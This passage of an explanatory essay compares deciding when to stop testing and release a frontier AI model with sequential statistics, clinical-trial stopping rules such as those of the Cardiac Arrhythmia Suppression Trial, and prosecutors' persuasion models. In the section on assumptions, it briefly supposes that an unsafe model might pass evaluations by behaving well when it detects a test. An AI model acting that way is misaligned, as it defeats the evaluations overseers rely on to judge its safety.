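# When to stop testing and release a frontier AI model: a comparison with clinical trials and criminal prosecution

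## When to stop gathering evidence and act

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI system, usually built around a large language model, that is among the most capable any developer has built. Before giving customers access, the developer runs pre-release evaluations. Testers check whether the model can help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, whether it behaves as its developer intends, and whether its safeguards, such as classifiers that block dangerous requests, withstand attempts to get around them. Some developers then use staged release, in which they give the model to a small group first and use what they learn to decide at each step whether to widen access. General release makes the model available to any customer.

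At any point in this process, the developer can release the model, abandon it, or keep testing. Testing takes money and time, and nobody knows beforehand whether the next round will find anything important. Statisticians call this an optimal stopping problem and have worked on it since the 1940s. A drug company faces the same kind of choice when it decides whether its trials have run long enough, and so does a prosecutor when deciding whether to take a case to trial or keep investigating.

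### Wald's sequential problem

The mathematics of when to stop gathering evidence began as war work. QuantEcon's *A Bayesian Formulation of Friedman and Wald's Problem* recounts that Milton Friedman and W. Allen Wallis encountered the question as analysts at the US government's Statistical Research Group at Columbia University. Standard practice was to choose a sample size, collect the whole sample and only then decide. In *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945), the statistician Abraham Wald dropped the fixed sample size and had the tester review the evidence after every observation to decide whether to stop.

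The tester wants to learn the state, a fixed but unknown fact with two possible values. For an AI developer, the state is whether the model is safe to release. Each round of testing takes time and money and gives a noisy result. Safe models do better on average, but either kind can pass or fail a given round. When the tester stops, they make a final choice to approve or refuse. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) uses a version of this set-up in which evidence arrives continuously. Delay adds to the expense of the research and postpones any benefit from approval, which makes that benefit count for less.

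The tester's belief is the probability of the favorable state given all the evidence so far. Bayes's rule, which governs how the belief should change, takes its simplest form in odds. Odds of 4 to 1 that a model is safe correspond to a belief of 4/5, or 80%. After each result,

new odds = old odds × (chance of this result if safe ÷ chance of this result if unsafe).

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio of the result. When the rounds are independent, the ratios multiply, so a long record of passes and failures reduces to a single number, their product. Two records with the same product leave the tester with the same belief, whatever order the results came in.

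The best rule sets two fixed thresholds for the tester's belief. The tester approves when the belief reaches the upper one (the approval standard), refuses when it reaches the lower one (the abandonment standard), and keeps testing while it lies between them. Because the state does not change and each round costs the same, the current belief contains everything about the past that matters for the next decision. The tester therefore ignores the money already spent on testing and the number of rounds already run.

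### Setting the boundaries by error rates

Wald's own test does without a starting belief. The tester chooses two error rates instead: a, the chance of approving a model that is in fact unsafe (false approval), and b, the chance of refusing one that is in fact safe (false refusal). The tester then follows the running product of likelihood ratios, approves once it rises to an upper boundary, and refuses once it falls to a lower one. Wald's approximate values for the boundaries are

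upper boundary = (1 − b)/a, and lower boundary = b/(1 − a).

The formulas follow from the likelihood ratio at which testing stops. Every run of results that ends in approval has a ratio at or above the upper boundary, B, so it is at least B times as likely to come from a safe model as from an unsafe one. Adding up all such runs shows that the chance of approving a safe model, 1 − b, is at least B times the chance of approving an unsafe one, a. B is therefore at most (1 − b)/a. The same argument for runs that end in refusal shows that the lower boundary is at least b/(1 − a). As the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test* explains, both relations are exact if the ratio always lands right on a boundary when testing stops. Usually the last result takes the ratio slightly past the boundary, so the formulas are close approximations.

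If the tester wants both error rates at 5%, the upper boundary is 0.95/0.05 = 19 and the lower one is 1/19. The evidence must favor "safe" by a factor of 19 before approval, and "unsafe" by the same factor before refusal. Even if the evidence overshoots a boundary, neither error rate can exceed 1/19, or about 5.3%.

These error rates are different from the tester's confidence that the model is safe, and confusing the two leads to bad decisions. If a tester initially thought the model was equally likely to be safe or unsafe, reaching the upper boundary would raise the odds that it is safe to 19:1, or 95%. If only one model in ten were safe to begin with, the same evidence would raise the odds from 1:9 to 19:9, or only 68%, even though the test's error rates would be the same.

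A tester can finish sooner by deciding as the results come in. In *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (1948), Wald and Wolfowitz proved that the sequential test needs the fewest observations on average of any test with error rates as low, whichever of the two states is true. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, it often needs at most half as many observations as a test of fixed size. Statisticians likewise analyze the data of a drug trial while it is running so that the trial can stop early.

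### A worked example

Error rates leave out how much each mistake costs. To bring that in, suppose that releasing a safe model is worth +1 to the developer, releasing an unsafe one is worth −9, and withholding the model is worth 0. With belief p that the model is safe, releasing it now is worth

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 9 = 10p − 9.

The expected value of release is zero at p = 0.9, where p is the developer's probability that the model is safe. A developer who had to decide immediately would release above this cutoff, withhold below it, and be indifferent at it. In odds, the cutoff is 9 to 1, the ratio of the loss from an unsafe release to the gain from a safe one. The cutoff depends heavily on how bad an unsafe release would be. If the loss were 999 instead of 9, the cutoff would be 99.9%.

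Suppose a safe model passes a round of tests 80% of the time and an unsafe one passes 40% of the time. A pass then doubles the odds that the model is safe, because its likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.4 = 2, and a failure divides those odds by three, because its ratio is 0.2/0.6 = 1/3. One pass and one failure together leave the odds at two-thirds of their starting value.

Each of four straight passes doubles the odds, taking them from even to 16 to 1. The belief is now 16/17, or about 94%, which is above the cutoff. Releasing the model is worth 10 × 16/17 − 9 = 7/17, or about 0.41, so a developer who looked no further would release it.

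Consider one more round instead, with release only if the model passes. The chance that the model is safe and passes is 16/17 × 0.8 = 12.8/17, and this brings +1. The chance that it is unsafe and passes anyway is 1/17 × 0.4 = 0.4/17, and this brings −9. If the model fails, the odds drop to 16/3, or 5.3 to 1, a belief of 84%. That is below the cutoff, so the developer withholds the model and gets 0. The total is

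(12.8 − 9 × 0.4)/17 = 9.2/17, or about 0.54.

The extra round raises the expected result from 0.41 to 0.54. The difference, 2.2/17 or about 0.13, is the value of waiting: what the developer gains by keeping the decision open for another round, before counting the cost of delay. If a round of delay costs less than about 0.13, the developer should test on. (The exact limit is slightly higher, about 0.14, because after a failure the developer could also go on testing, where this calculation has it give up.)

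All of that gain comes from cases where the model fails and the developer avoids a release that now looks unwise. If the model passes, the developer releases it, as it would have done without the extra round. A further test is worth running only if some result could change the decision, which is why its value shrinks as confidence grows. After a fifth pass the odds are 32 to 1, and one failure would lower them to 10.7 to 1, still above the cutoff. A single extra round with no others to follow would therefore be worth nothing.

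Working back from these payoffs, a method called backward induction, gives the whole rule for any given cost of delay. QuantEcon credits the method to work by Kenneth Arrow and colleagues in 1949. The table gives the best action at two costs per round for a developer who can test indefinitely.

| Odds that the model is safe | Belief | Value of releasing now | Best action if a round costs 0.05 | Best action if a round costs 0.10 |
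|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50% | −4.00 | test | abandon |
| 2 to 1 | 67% | −2.33 | test | abandon |
| 4 to 1 | 80% | −1.00 | test | test |
| 8 to 1 | 89% | −0.11 | test | test |
| 16 to 1 | 94% | 0.41 | test | test |
| 32 to 1 | 97% | 0.70 | test | release |
| 64 to 1 | 98.5% | 0.85 | release | release |

When each round of testing costs more, the standards for releasing a model and for giving up on it move closer together. Five straight passes are enough for release at a cost of 0.10 a round, compared with six at 0.05. The standard for giving up moves further. At 0.05, a developer who starts from even odds that the model is safe should run the first round and give up if the model fails. The odds are then 1 to 3, and even the shortest way back above the cutoff is five passes in a row, which has a 9% chance of happening. At 0.10, a developer should not start testing at even odds, but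 only if the model already looks more likely safe than not by a good margin.

### Why irreversibility raises the standard

At both costs in the table, the developer keeps testing at 94%, above the 90% cutoff, because a release is final.

The effect is largest at the cutoff. At odds of 9 to 1, a developer who must choose now gets a value of 0 from either releasing or withholding. One more round of testing, with release only on a pass, is worth 0.9 × 0.8 − 9 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.36. Unless the loss from a round of delay is greater than that, releasing as soon as the odds reach the cutoff is a mistake. The approval standard is at higher odds, where the value of waiting has fallen to equal the loss from delay.

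Suppose instead that the developer could recall the model without loss, and that an unsafe model did no harm before the recall. After four passes, the developer could release at once, run the fifth round with the model already in use, and withdraw the model if it failed. It would get the 0.54 without delay. Waiting would gain it nothing, so it could sensibly release at any belief above the cutoff and revise the decision as results came in. The assumption of no harm before the recall is a strong one, because withdrawing a model stops further harm but does not repair harm already done. The ability to withdraw a model therefore removes only part of the reason to wait.

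In Wald's problem, refusal is as final as approval. For an AI developer it seldom is, because a model withheld this month can be tested further next month. Release is final, so the developer needs to be surer before releasing a model than before withholding it. But testing should not go on forever, because withholding a safe model also forgoes its benefits. In the example, a developer that loses 0.15 with each round of testing should release the model after it passes for the fourth time, when there is still a 6% chance that it is unsafe.

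### What the model assumes

The rule is only as good as the picture behind it, which rests on five assumptions.

Wald's test assumes that the thing being tested does not change. An AI developer, however, may retrain the model or strengthen its safeguards between rounds of testing, and users may find new ways to misuse it after the last round. Earlier results then describe something slightly different from what the developer has to judge. Safety is also a matter of degree, while Wald's test is built to decide between two specific values. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, when the truth lies between those values, the procedure can lose its optimality and may even need more observations on average than a test of fixed size.

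The example assumes that the tests are informative and that the tester knows how informative they are. It has safe models passing 80% of the time and unsafe ones 40%. If an unsafe model passed 70% of the time, because the tests were too easy or because the model behaved well when it detected a test, each pass would multiply the odds by only 1.14, and it would take 17 straight passes to get from even odds to above the cutoff. A developer who still believed the 40% figure would think four passes were enough. Repeating much the same test causes a similar error, because the second pass adds little new information and multiplying by the full ratio again counts the same evidence twice.

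Staged release splits one irreversible act into several smaller steps. Each step exposes more people to the model and produces evidence that no laboratory test could. How easily a step can be reversed depends on the form of release. A developer can switch off a hosted model because it runs on servers the developer controls. Open weights are files that anyone can download and keep, so the developer cannot recall them.

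The table is based on a known cost of delay. Whether a developer at even odds should test or give up depends on whether that cost is 0.05 or 0.10. Real developers have to guess the cost, and part of it depends on what a competitor will do in the meantime, which they can't control.

Finally, in Wald's model the same statistician pays for the evidence, judges it, makes the decision, and bears the consequences of being wrong. When a company gathers the evidence and a regulator or court decides, the two may want different standards. Henry and Ottaviani build their theory of drug approval on that difference.

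Apart from that last assumption, medicine and criminal law fit this picture fairly well. A drug either works or doesn't, a defendant is either guilty or not, and approval or trial ends the gathering of evidence, at least for a time. *Slow persuasion* (Escudé and Sinander, 2023) mainly studies a different situation, in which the decision-maker can choose a new action at every moment. It cites Henry and Ottaviani and a 2020 paper by Siegel and Strulovici for models in which the party gathering the evidence stops for good and the decision follows.

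## Clinical trials: stopping rules fixed before the data arrive

A clinical trial assigns patients at random to a new treatment or to a control, such as a placebo or the usual care, and compares how the two groups do. Wald's test requires a statistician to update the evidence after every patient, which few trials can do. Pocock (1978) explained in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* that a response can take months or years to show, records arrive late from several hospitals, and the people running the trial have other work. So they looked at the results only from time to time. Pocock surveyed 40 cancer trials. The organizers of 33 had analyzed results partway through, most often every four or six months. Of the 38 organizers who answered a further question, 22 had no rule for when to stop.

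A group sequential design keeps these occasional looks at the data, but before the first patient enrolls, the organizers fix how many times they will look and how strong the result must be at each look to justify stopping.

### How repeated looks inflate error

Trials usually measure the difference between two groups with a z-score, which is the observed difference divided by its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference). If the treatment has no effect, the z-score will still be above 1.96 or below -1.96 by chance in 5% of trials, so a single analysis at the end that uses 1.96 as its limit has a 5% chance of a false positive. Researchers call this testing "at the 5% level" or requiring a p-value below 0.05.

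Checking a trial's results several times against the same limit, and stopping the first time they cross it, raises the chance of a false positive. SISCER's *Interim Monitoring* (2023), the slides of a summer course in clinical statistics at the University of Washington, gives a false positive rate of 8.3% for two equally spaced looks, 14.2% for five and 24.8% for twenty. If the looks continue indefinitely, a false positive is certain eventually.

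Five unrelated tests would have an even higher error rate of 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%. The looks in a trial are related because each includes all the data from earlier looks, so a trial that shows no difference at the third look is unlikely to show a large one at the fourth.

### Boundaries for five looks

The remedy is to set the limit above 1.96. In 1977 Pocock proposed using the same higher limit at every look. Two years later Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a limit that starts very high and falls with each look. The table shows both for five equally spaced looks, with the total chance of a false positive held at 5%.

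| Look | Share of the data | Pocock: z-score needed | Pocock: p-value | O'Brien-Fleming: z-score needed | O'Brien-Fleming: p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2.413 | 0.0158 | 4.562 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 40% | 2.413 | 0.0158 | 3.226 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 60% | 2.413 | 0.0158 | 2.634 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 80% | 2.413 | 0.0158 | 2.281 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 100% | 2.413 | 0.0158 | 2.040 | 0.041 |

Pocock applied the constant limit to a real comparison of two drug combinations for lymphoma. At the fifth and last analysis, tumors had shrunk in 31 of 59 patients on one combination and 23 of 67 on the other, a difference with a p-value of about 0.04. That would have counted as a finding if the trial had been analyzed only once, but it was above the limit of 0.0158 for five analyses, and Pocock called the result "interesting but inconclusive".

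The O'Brien-Fleming limit at look i is 4.562/√i. Multiplying a z-score by the square root of the share of data collected gives a running total of the treatment's advantage, and on that scale the limit is 2.040 at every look. The trial stops as soon as the total reaches the level required at the final look. Reaching that level with a fifth of the patients requires an average advantage per patient five times as large.

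Early looks increase the number of patients a trial needs, because they require a stricter final limit, which makes a real effect harder to detect. In SISCER's example, a trial that needs 165 patients in each group with no early looks needs 168 with four looks under an O'Brien-Fleming type of rule and 195 under a Pocock type. *Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials* found a similar gap when it re-planned a completed trial in multiple myeloma, with 702 patients under the O'Brien-Fleming type and 838 under the Pocock type. However, the Pocock type would have ended that trial at the second look because the treatment showed too little promise, while the O'Brien-Fleming type would have let it continue. Even so, SISCER reports that Pocock advises against using the constant limit.

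### Spending the error a little at a time

Both sets of limits assume equally spaced looks, but a committee that meets twice a year cannot arrange for exactly 40% of the deaths in a trial to have happened by its second meeting. In 1983 Gordon Lan and David DeMets removed the need for equal spacing by fixing in advance how much of the permitted error a trial may have used by the time it has a given share, t, of its planned information. In a trial that compares survival, t is the number of deaths so far divided by the number planned.

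Take the half of the 5% that concerns a false finding of benefit, which is 2.5%. The most popular spending function, which gives limits close to O'Brien and Fleming's, is

error spent by t = 2 × [1 − Φ(2.2414/√t)],

where Φ(x) is the chance that a z-score falls below x when there is no effect. At t = 1 the formula gives the full 0.025. A version that resembles Pocock's limits is

error spent by t = 0.025 × ln[1 + (e − 1)t].

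SISCER gives the example of a trial planned to run until 200 deaths. If the first look comes after 58 deaths (t = 0.29), the first formula allows a false-positive probability of 0.00003. The limit is therefore a z-score of 4.00, which chance alone would exceed with that probability. At a second look after 110 deaths, the cumulative allowance is 0.0025. The statistician sets the second limit at 2.81 so that the combined chance of a false positive at either look equals that amount. The final limit is 1.97, hardly above the ordinary 1.96. The Pocock-like formula would have allowed a false-positive probability of 0.010 by the first look, two-fifths of the total for the whole trial.

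The method, which remains the standard approach, lets the dates of the looks move as long as nobody moves them because of the results. *Exhausting the type I error level in event-driven group-sequential designs* (2025) reports that O'Brien-Fleming spending is the most common choice in its authors' experience, because a trial that stops early has little data on side effects and only a large benefit can make up for that. Newer methods drop the schedule. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) covers monitoring that stays valid whenever anyone looks. According to *On Bayesian Sequential Clinical Trial Designs* (2021), a rule based on the updated belief also stays valid whenever anyone looks, provided its threshold is high enough relative to the starting belief.

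### Who decides, and for what reason

When a trial's results cross a stopping boundary, the sponsor still decides whether to end the trial. In most large trials, a data and safety monitoring board first makes a recommendation, which the sponsor almost always follows. SISCER describes the board as three to nine outside experts, mainly doctors, with one or two statisticians and an ethicist. The board sees the results for each group, but the sponsor and the investigators do not, because doctors who know which treatment is ahead may change how they recruit and treat patients.

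DeMets, Pocock and Julian (1999) write in *The agonising negative trend in monitoring of clinical trials* that for a data monitoring committee to be independent, its members should not represent the sponsor or the investigators, hold any investment in the sponsor, or earn more than ordinary consulting rates.

A board may recommend stopping because the treatment clearly works, because it does harm, or because the trial has little chance of showing a benefit, which statisticians call futility. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) describes a case of each. A Brazilian trial of clot removal after stroke stopped for benefit when 174 of 690 planned patients had completed follow-up. A trial of intensive glucose control after stroke stopped for futility after 1,151 of 1,400 patients, with good outcomes in 20.5% of the intensive group and 21.6%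 of the other. The sponsor of atabecestat, an Alzheimer's drug, ended its trial after 557 of 1,650 patients because of signs of liver damage.

The usual calculation for futility is conditional power, the chance that the trial would end with a significant result, given the data so far and an assumption about the patients still to come. Boards commonly consider stopping when conditional power drops below 10% or 20%. A futility rule cannot raise the rate of false positives, because a trial stopped under it ends without a finding, but it will sometimes stop a trial of a treatment that works.

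The boundary for harm is often easier to cross than the one for benefit. In a trial of the heart drug metoprolol that DeMets and colleagues describe, stopping early for benefit required a z-score of 3.5, while the limit for harm began at 2.6 and later fell to 2.3. Evidence of benefit has to be strong enough to convince doctors to adopt a treatment, and a mistaken finding may leave patients taking a useless drug for years. When a new drug appears to be killing people, the board needs much less than proof to stop the trial, since doctors who are not yet using the drug will continue without it.

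A boundary for harm that is too easy to cross can also end a trial of a drug that works. Early in a trial of atenolol after heart attacks, deaths were higher on the drug by two standard errors. The board let the trial continue, and with 16,000 patients it ended with 15% lower mortality on atenolol. But continuing too long can harm patients. A small earlier trial had suggested that vesnarinone, a heart-failure drug, halved deaths, so the board of a larger trial let it continue after any benefit had become very unlikely. By the end, 292 patients on the higher dose had died, against 242 on placebo.

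### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The case for demanding proof of harm is strongest when doctors already prescribe the drug. In the 1980s, doctors gave encainide and flecainide to many heart attack survivors with irregular extra heartbeats. Survivors with these extra beats were more likely to die suddenly, and the drugs suppressed the beats very well. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), sponsored by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, tested whether suppressing them with these drugs or a third, moricizine, saved lives.

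*The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (DeMets and Friedman) reports that enrollment began in June 1987 with a target of 4,400 patients. Each patient took one or more of the trial drugs in a run-in period. Those whose extra heartbeats fell by at least 80% were then randomly assigned to the drug that had worked or to a matching placebo. The main outcome was death or cardiac arrest due to arrhythmia.

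The investigators were so sure the treatment would help that they planned a one-sided test for benefit at the 5% level. Before enrollment started, the board asked for 2.5%, which requires the same evidence for benefit as an ordinary two-sided 5% test. It also added a matching boundary for harm, which it called advisory so that it could still use its own judgment. The trial's unusual spending function released half of the 2.5% steadily over the course of the trial and kept the other half for the final analysis.

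The board first saw outcomes in September 1988, with the groups labeled only X and Y. There had been 3 events among 576 patients in one group and 19 among 571 in the other. SISCER calculates a z-score of 3.43, which would have crossed the limit of 3.22. But these 22 events were only about 5% of the number expected, and the board chose to wait without asking which group was which. Late reports from the clinics changed the counts for that date to 10 and 22, which would not have crossed the limit. The harm was real, but if the board had stopped the trial in September, these reports would have weakened its evidence.

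By January 1989 the gap had widened, and the coordinating center alerted the sponsor. The board learned on a conference call in March that the group with more deaths was the one taking the drugs. It asked for a check of the treatment codes and a search for unreported events, then met on April 16 and 17. By then there had been 48 events, 35 of them among patients on active drugs. The expected total had been revised from 425 to 300, so the trial had 16% of its expected information. The z-score for harm was 3.22, above the limit of 2.97.

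The pills carried the right labels, the groups had been similar at the start, and the harm appeared across subgroups. The board recommended stopping encainide and flecainide. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the toll after an average of ten months:

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 730 | 725 |
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |
| Arrhythmic deaths and nonfatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |

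That is about one extra death for every 22 patients treated. The final count of deaths and resuscitated cardiac arrests was 63 on the drugs and 26 on placebo.

Too few events had occurred in the moricizine part of the trial to judge the drug, and those few slightly favored it, so the board let that part continue with a placebo group added to the run-in. In the first trial every patient had taken an active drug during the run-in, so nobody could tell whether more of these sick patients had died in that period than would have died anyway. By July 1991, 15 patients had died suddenly on moricizine during the two-week run-in, compared with 3 on placebo. In the main comparison, the conditional power had fallen below 10%. The board ended the trial because of the early harm and the low prospect of later benefit.

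### When the measured outcome is a stand-in

The extra heartbeats were a surrogate endpoint, a measurement used in place of the outcome patients care about because it is quicker or cheaper to observe. Regulators had approved encainide and flecainide for serious arrhythmias based on this measurement. Extra beats were associated with sudden death, so it seemed reasonable to expect that drugs that removed them would prevent sudden deaths.

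CAST tested that reasoning unusually cleanly, because it compared only patients whose extra beats had already responded to the drugs. Mortality still more than doubled among those who then took them. A surrogate may correlate with an outcome because both reflect the same damage to the heart, in which case suppressing the surrogate does not remove the danger. A drug can also affect the outcome in ways that the surrogate does not reflect. A surrogate can stand in for survival only if it captures the drug's whole effect on survival, and only trials that measure both can show that it does.

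A drug could suppress extra heartbeats whether it prevented deaths or caused them. The likelihood ratio for suppression was therefore close to 1, so suppression was weak evidence that a drug saved lives, even when it occurred in many patients.

CAST studied only people with a recent heart attack and mild or no symptoms, and the preliminary report left open whether the result applied to anyone else. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* argues that guidelines later extended the warning to other forms of heart disease and to related drugs without data on them.

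### Do trials that stop early exaggerate?

CAST stopped for harm. When a trial instead stops early for benefit, it tends to overestimate how well the treatment works, because it is most likely to cross the upper boundary when chance has favored the treatment. The boundaries limit how often a useless treatment appears to work, but they do not correct this overestimate.

Bassler and colleagues (2010) measured the effect by comparing 91 trials that had stopped early for benefit with 424 that had addressed the same questions without doing so. The protocol for their study, *Stopping randomized trials early for benefit*, had predicted that stopping rules would tend to catch trials "at a random high". On average, the relative risk in the stopped trials was 0.71 times that in the others. If the completed trials of a drug showed a 20% reduction in deaths, a stopped trial would typically have shown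 a 43% reduction. The gap was widest in trials with fewer than 500 events.

Statisticians who defend early stopping reply that this comparison makes the exaggeration look larger than it is, because the trials that continue understate the effect. Suppose many identical trials test a drug that works, each with an 80% chance of detecting the effect in a single final analysis. Each trial also has one interim analysis halfway through and stops if its test statistic passes the O'Brien-Fleming limit of 2.796. About 21% of the trials stop there, and on average they overstate the effect by 70%. The rest understate it by 9% on average, because the trials with the largest early results are no longer among them. When each trial is weighted by its amount of data, the average across all of them is exactly the true effect. A review that left out the stopped trials would therefore underestimate it.

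The objection is correct, but it helps someone who has the results of all the trials. A doctor reading a single trial that stopped early should still expect the true benefit to be smaller than the published one. The 9% in the example is also far too small to explain most of the gap that Bassler and colleagues found, and it applies only to comparison trials that could also have stopped early.

Defenders of early stopping also have an ethical argument, described in *Initiation and continuation of randomized trials after the publication of a trial*. Stopping spares patients in the control group from going without a treatment that works, and it gets the treatment to everyone else sooner. A somewhat inflated estimate can be acceptable if the treatment is clearly better. It is less acceptable when the decision also depends on the size of the benefit, as it does for a drug with serious side effects.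 To give readers enough detail to judge, the current reporting standard, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, tells authors to state why a trial stopped, who made the decision, and what part the funder played.

### What a model release may lack

Before they have any results, a trial's organizers register a protocol that names the main outcome, the interim analyses and the stopping limits. An AI developer may also write down its tests and pass marks in advance. But if it can add, drop or rerun a test after seeing the scores, it has the same freedom as an investigator who tests the accumulating data five times at the 5% level, and its error rate is no longer the one it planned for.

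CAST revealed the danger of encainide and flecainide mainly because it had a control group. According to *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1990), drug companies already had data on more than 3,000 patients taking the drugs, with no sign of the danger. Heart patients die often enough that extra deaths do not stand out without a comparison to similar patients not taking the drug. Cyberattacks and fraud likewise happen without any new model. Before a model's release, testers can compare people working with and without it, but once everyone has access at the same time, there is no control group left.

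The tablet in a clinical trial stays the same from the first interim analysis to the last, so a statistician can add up the patients and calculate that the trial has collected, for example, 16% of its planned information. Test results for an AI model can't be added up this way if its developer keeps changing the model between rounds.

The members of CAST's board gained nothing from either result, and a public institute paid for the trial. When a developer tests its own model, the people who judge the results may hold shares in the company and know what a delay would cost it. Using outside testers partly removes this conflict of interest. To do what a monitoring board does, they would also need to see the results before the release decision, and the developer would need to usually follow their advice.

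## Prosecutors: gathering evidence before going to trial

A prosecutor gathers evidence for someone else's decision and, unlike a drug trial's monitoring board, usually wants a particular result. In economists' models of this situation, the prosecutor is the informer and the judge or jury is the decision-maker. The state, or unknown fact, is whether the defendant is guilty. The decision-maker's cutoff is the probability of guilt at which convicting and acquitting seem equally good.

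### Why going to trial is final

A prosecutor can keep investigating for months or years before taking a case to trial. After an acquittal, the rule against double jeopardy bars a second prosecution for the same offense. In an American jury trial, the rule takes effect when the jurors are sworn in. A prosecutor who drops the charges before then can usually file them again, but one who loses at trial cannot, even if the defendant later confesses. Prosecutors may still retry a case if the jury cannot agree, and since 2005 England and Wales have allowed a second trial after an acquittal for the most serious crimes when new and compelling evidence appears.

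Evidence that turns up after an acquittal is therefore nearly useless to the prosecutor, which makes waiting valuable. Suppose a conviction is worth +1, an acquittal is worth −1, and the chance of conviction today is 60%. Going to trial now is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. A laboratory report due next month will either raise the chance of conviction to 90% or lower it to 30%, with equal probability. A prosecutor who waits for the report, and drops the case if it is bad, can expect 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.4. The prosecutor loses little by dropping the case because they can reopen it later.

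*Coordinated Justice* (Clark, 2026) gives elected prosecutors mixed motives of this kind. They gain from convictions and re-election, and lose from acquittals and from charging people whose guilt they cannot prove. Most of the persuasion models that follow use a simpler prosecutor, who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty and loses nothing from an acquittal.

### An investigation designed to convict

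In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) asked whether such a prosecutor can sway a judge who is rational and knows what the prosecutor wants. In their example, 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, and must by law report the full outcome.

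The judge acquits everyone if there is no investigation, and convicts only the guilty 30% of defendants if the investigation always uncovers the truth. The prosecutor can get more convictions with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and also 3/7 of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An incriminated defendant is then exactly 50% likely to be guilty, so the judge convicts all 60.

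No investigation can convict more than 60%. The judge convicts only at a belief of 50% or higher, so at least half of those convicted must be guilty. There are only 30 guilty defendants, which allows at most 60 convictions. In general, when the prior belief is below the cutoff,

highest possible chance of conviction = prior belief ÷ cutoff.

The investigation that wins the prosecutor the most convictions clears only innocent people and leaves the judge exactly 50% sure that each of the others is guilty. If it cleared any guilty defendants, the prosecutor could incriminate them too, which would add convictions and make the incriminating result more convincing. If it left the judge more than 50% sure of guilt, the prosecutor could incriminate a few more innocent people and the judge would still convict.

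The judge gains nothing from this evidence. Acquitting everyone would give the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100. After the investigation, the judge is right about all 40 people acquitted and 30 of the 60 convicted, which is also 70.

The prosecutor has an advantage because the verdict switches from acquittal to conviction when the judge's belief in guilt reaches 50%. Evidence can raise or lower that belief, but its average over all possible results stays at 30%. If punishment rose in proportion to the belief, the average punishment would be the same whatever the prosecutor investigated. With a cutoff, evidence that raises the belief to 50% secures a conviction, while evidence that lowers it to zero leaves the prosecutor no worse off, because the judge would have acquitted at 30% anyway.

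To design the investigation this precisely, the prosecutor has to know the share of defendants who are guilty. If it were 25%, the same investigation would incriminate 25 guilty people and about 32 innocent ones out of every 100 defendants. The judge would then see a 44% chance that an incriminated defendant was guilty, and would convict nobody. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies an inexperienced prosecutor who does not know the share and faces a judge who does.

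### Stopping at the judge's cutoff

Real investigators collect evidence a piece at a time and decide whether to go on. They cannot order a test that incriminates exactly 3/7 of innocent people. *A Theory of Influence* (Brocas and Carrillo, 2005), a working paper later published as *Influence through ignorance* (2007), showed that control over when to stop can be enough to influence a decision. In its model, evidence is free and everyone sees each piece as it arrives. The decision-maker acts only after the informer, who controls when to stop, has stopped.

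A prosecutor in this position stops gathering evidence as soon as the belief that the defendant is guilty reaches the judge's cutoff for conviction. More evidence could not improve on a conviction and might lead to an acquittal. Below the cutoff, the prosecutor continues, because the judge would acquit anyway and more evidence can only help.

The chance of success follows from the fact that the belief does not move on average. Suppose the prosecutor stops at an upper belief H or a lower belief L, starting from p, and let x be the chance of reaching H first. The average of the final beliefs must equal the starting one:

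xH + (1 − x)L = p, so x = (p − L)/(H − L).

With p = 0.3, H = 0.5 and L close to zero, x is 0.6 and an innocent defendant's chance of conviction is 3/7, both as before. The prosecutor gets the full benefit of Kamenica and Gentzkow's ideal investigation just by choosing when to stop.

As long as each piece of evidence moves the belief only slightly, its accuracy does not affect these chances. More accurate evidence only brings the belief to one of the two limits sooner. The cost of evidence does affect them, because a prosecutor who pays for evidence gives up on cases that look hopeless. If the prosecutor gives up when the belief falls to 10%, the chance of conviction is (0.3 − 0.1)/(0.5 − 0.1) = 50%.

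The table shows what happens to 100 defendants, 30 of them guilty.

| How the prosecutor investigates | Guilty people convicted | Innocent people convicted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No investigation | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Until the truth is certain | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| Stops at 50%, never gives up | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| Stops at 50%, gives up at 10% | 25 | 25 | 70 |
| Stops at 90%, never gives up | 30 | 3.3 | 96.7 |

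In the last row, the judge demands 90% certainty. The prosecutor wins 27 fewer convictions than with the 50% cutoff, and the 27 defendants who are no longer convicted are all innocent.

A judge who could investigate independently would have a similar effect. Brocas and Carrillo consider a decision-maker who can pay to learn the truth after the informer stops. Suppose a correct verdict is worth 1 to the judge and an independent inquiry costs 0.1. The judge would rather order the inquiry than risk a mistake whenever the belief in guilt is between 10% and 90%. The prosecutor therefore keeps gathering evidence until the belief reaches 90%, and the judge never has to order the inquiry. The possibility of an outside inquiry can improve the evidence even if nobody ever carries one out, provided the cost is low enough that the judge would be willing to order it. Competition between sources can also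 limit the informer. According to USC, the economists' university, they found that having several sources of information weakens the informer's influence and sometimes removes it.

The same reasoning applies to companies that test their own products. *Too much information?* (2008), a news report on the research, gives the example of a drug company that must publish every study. If early trials show no short-term side effects, the company may decide not to run follow-up trials, so the later evidence never exists and the company has hidden nothing.

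### Choosing the rules of the trial

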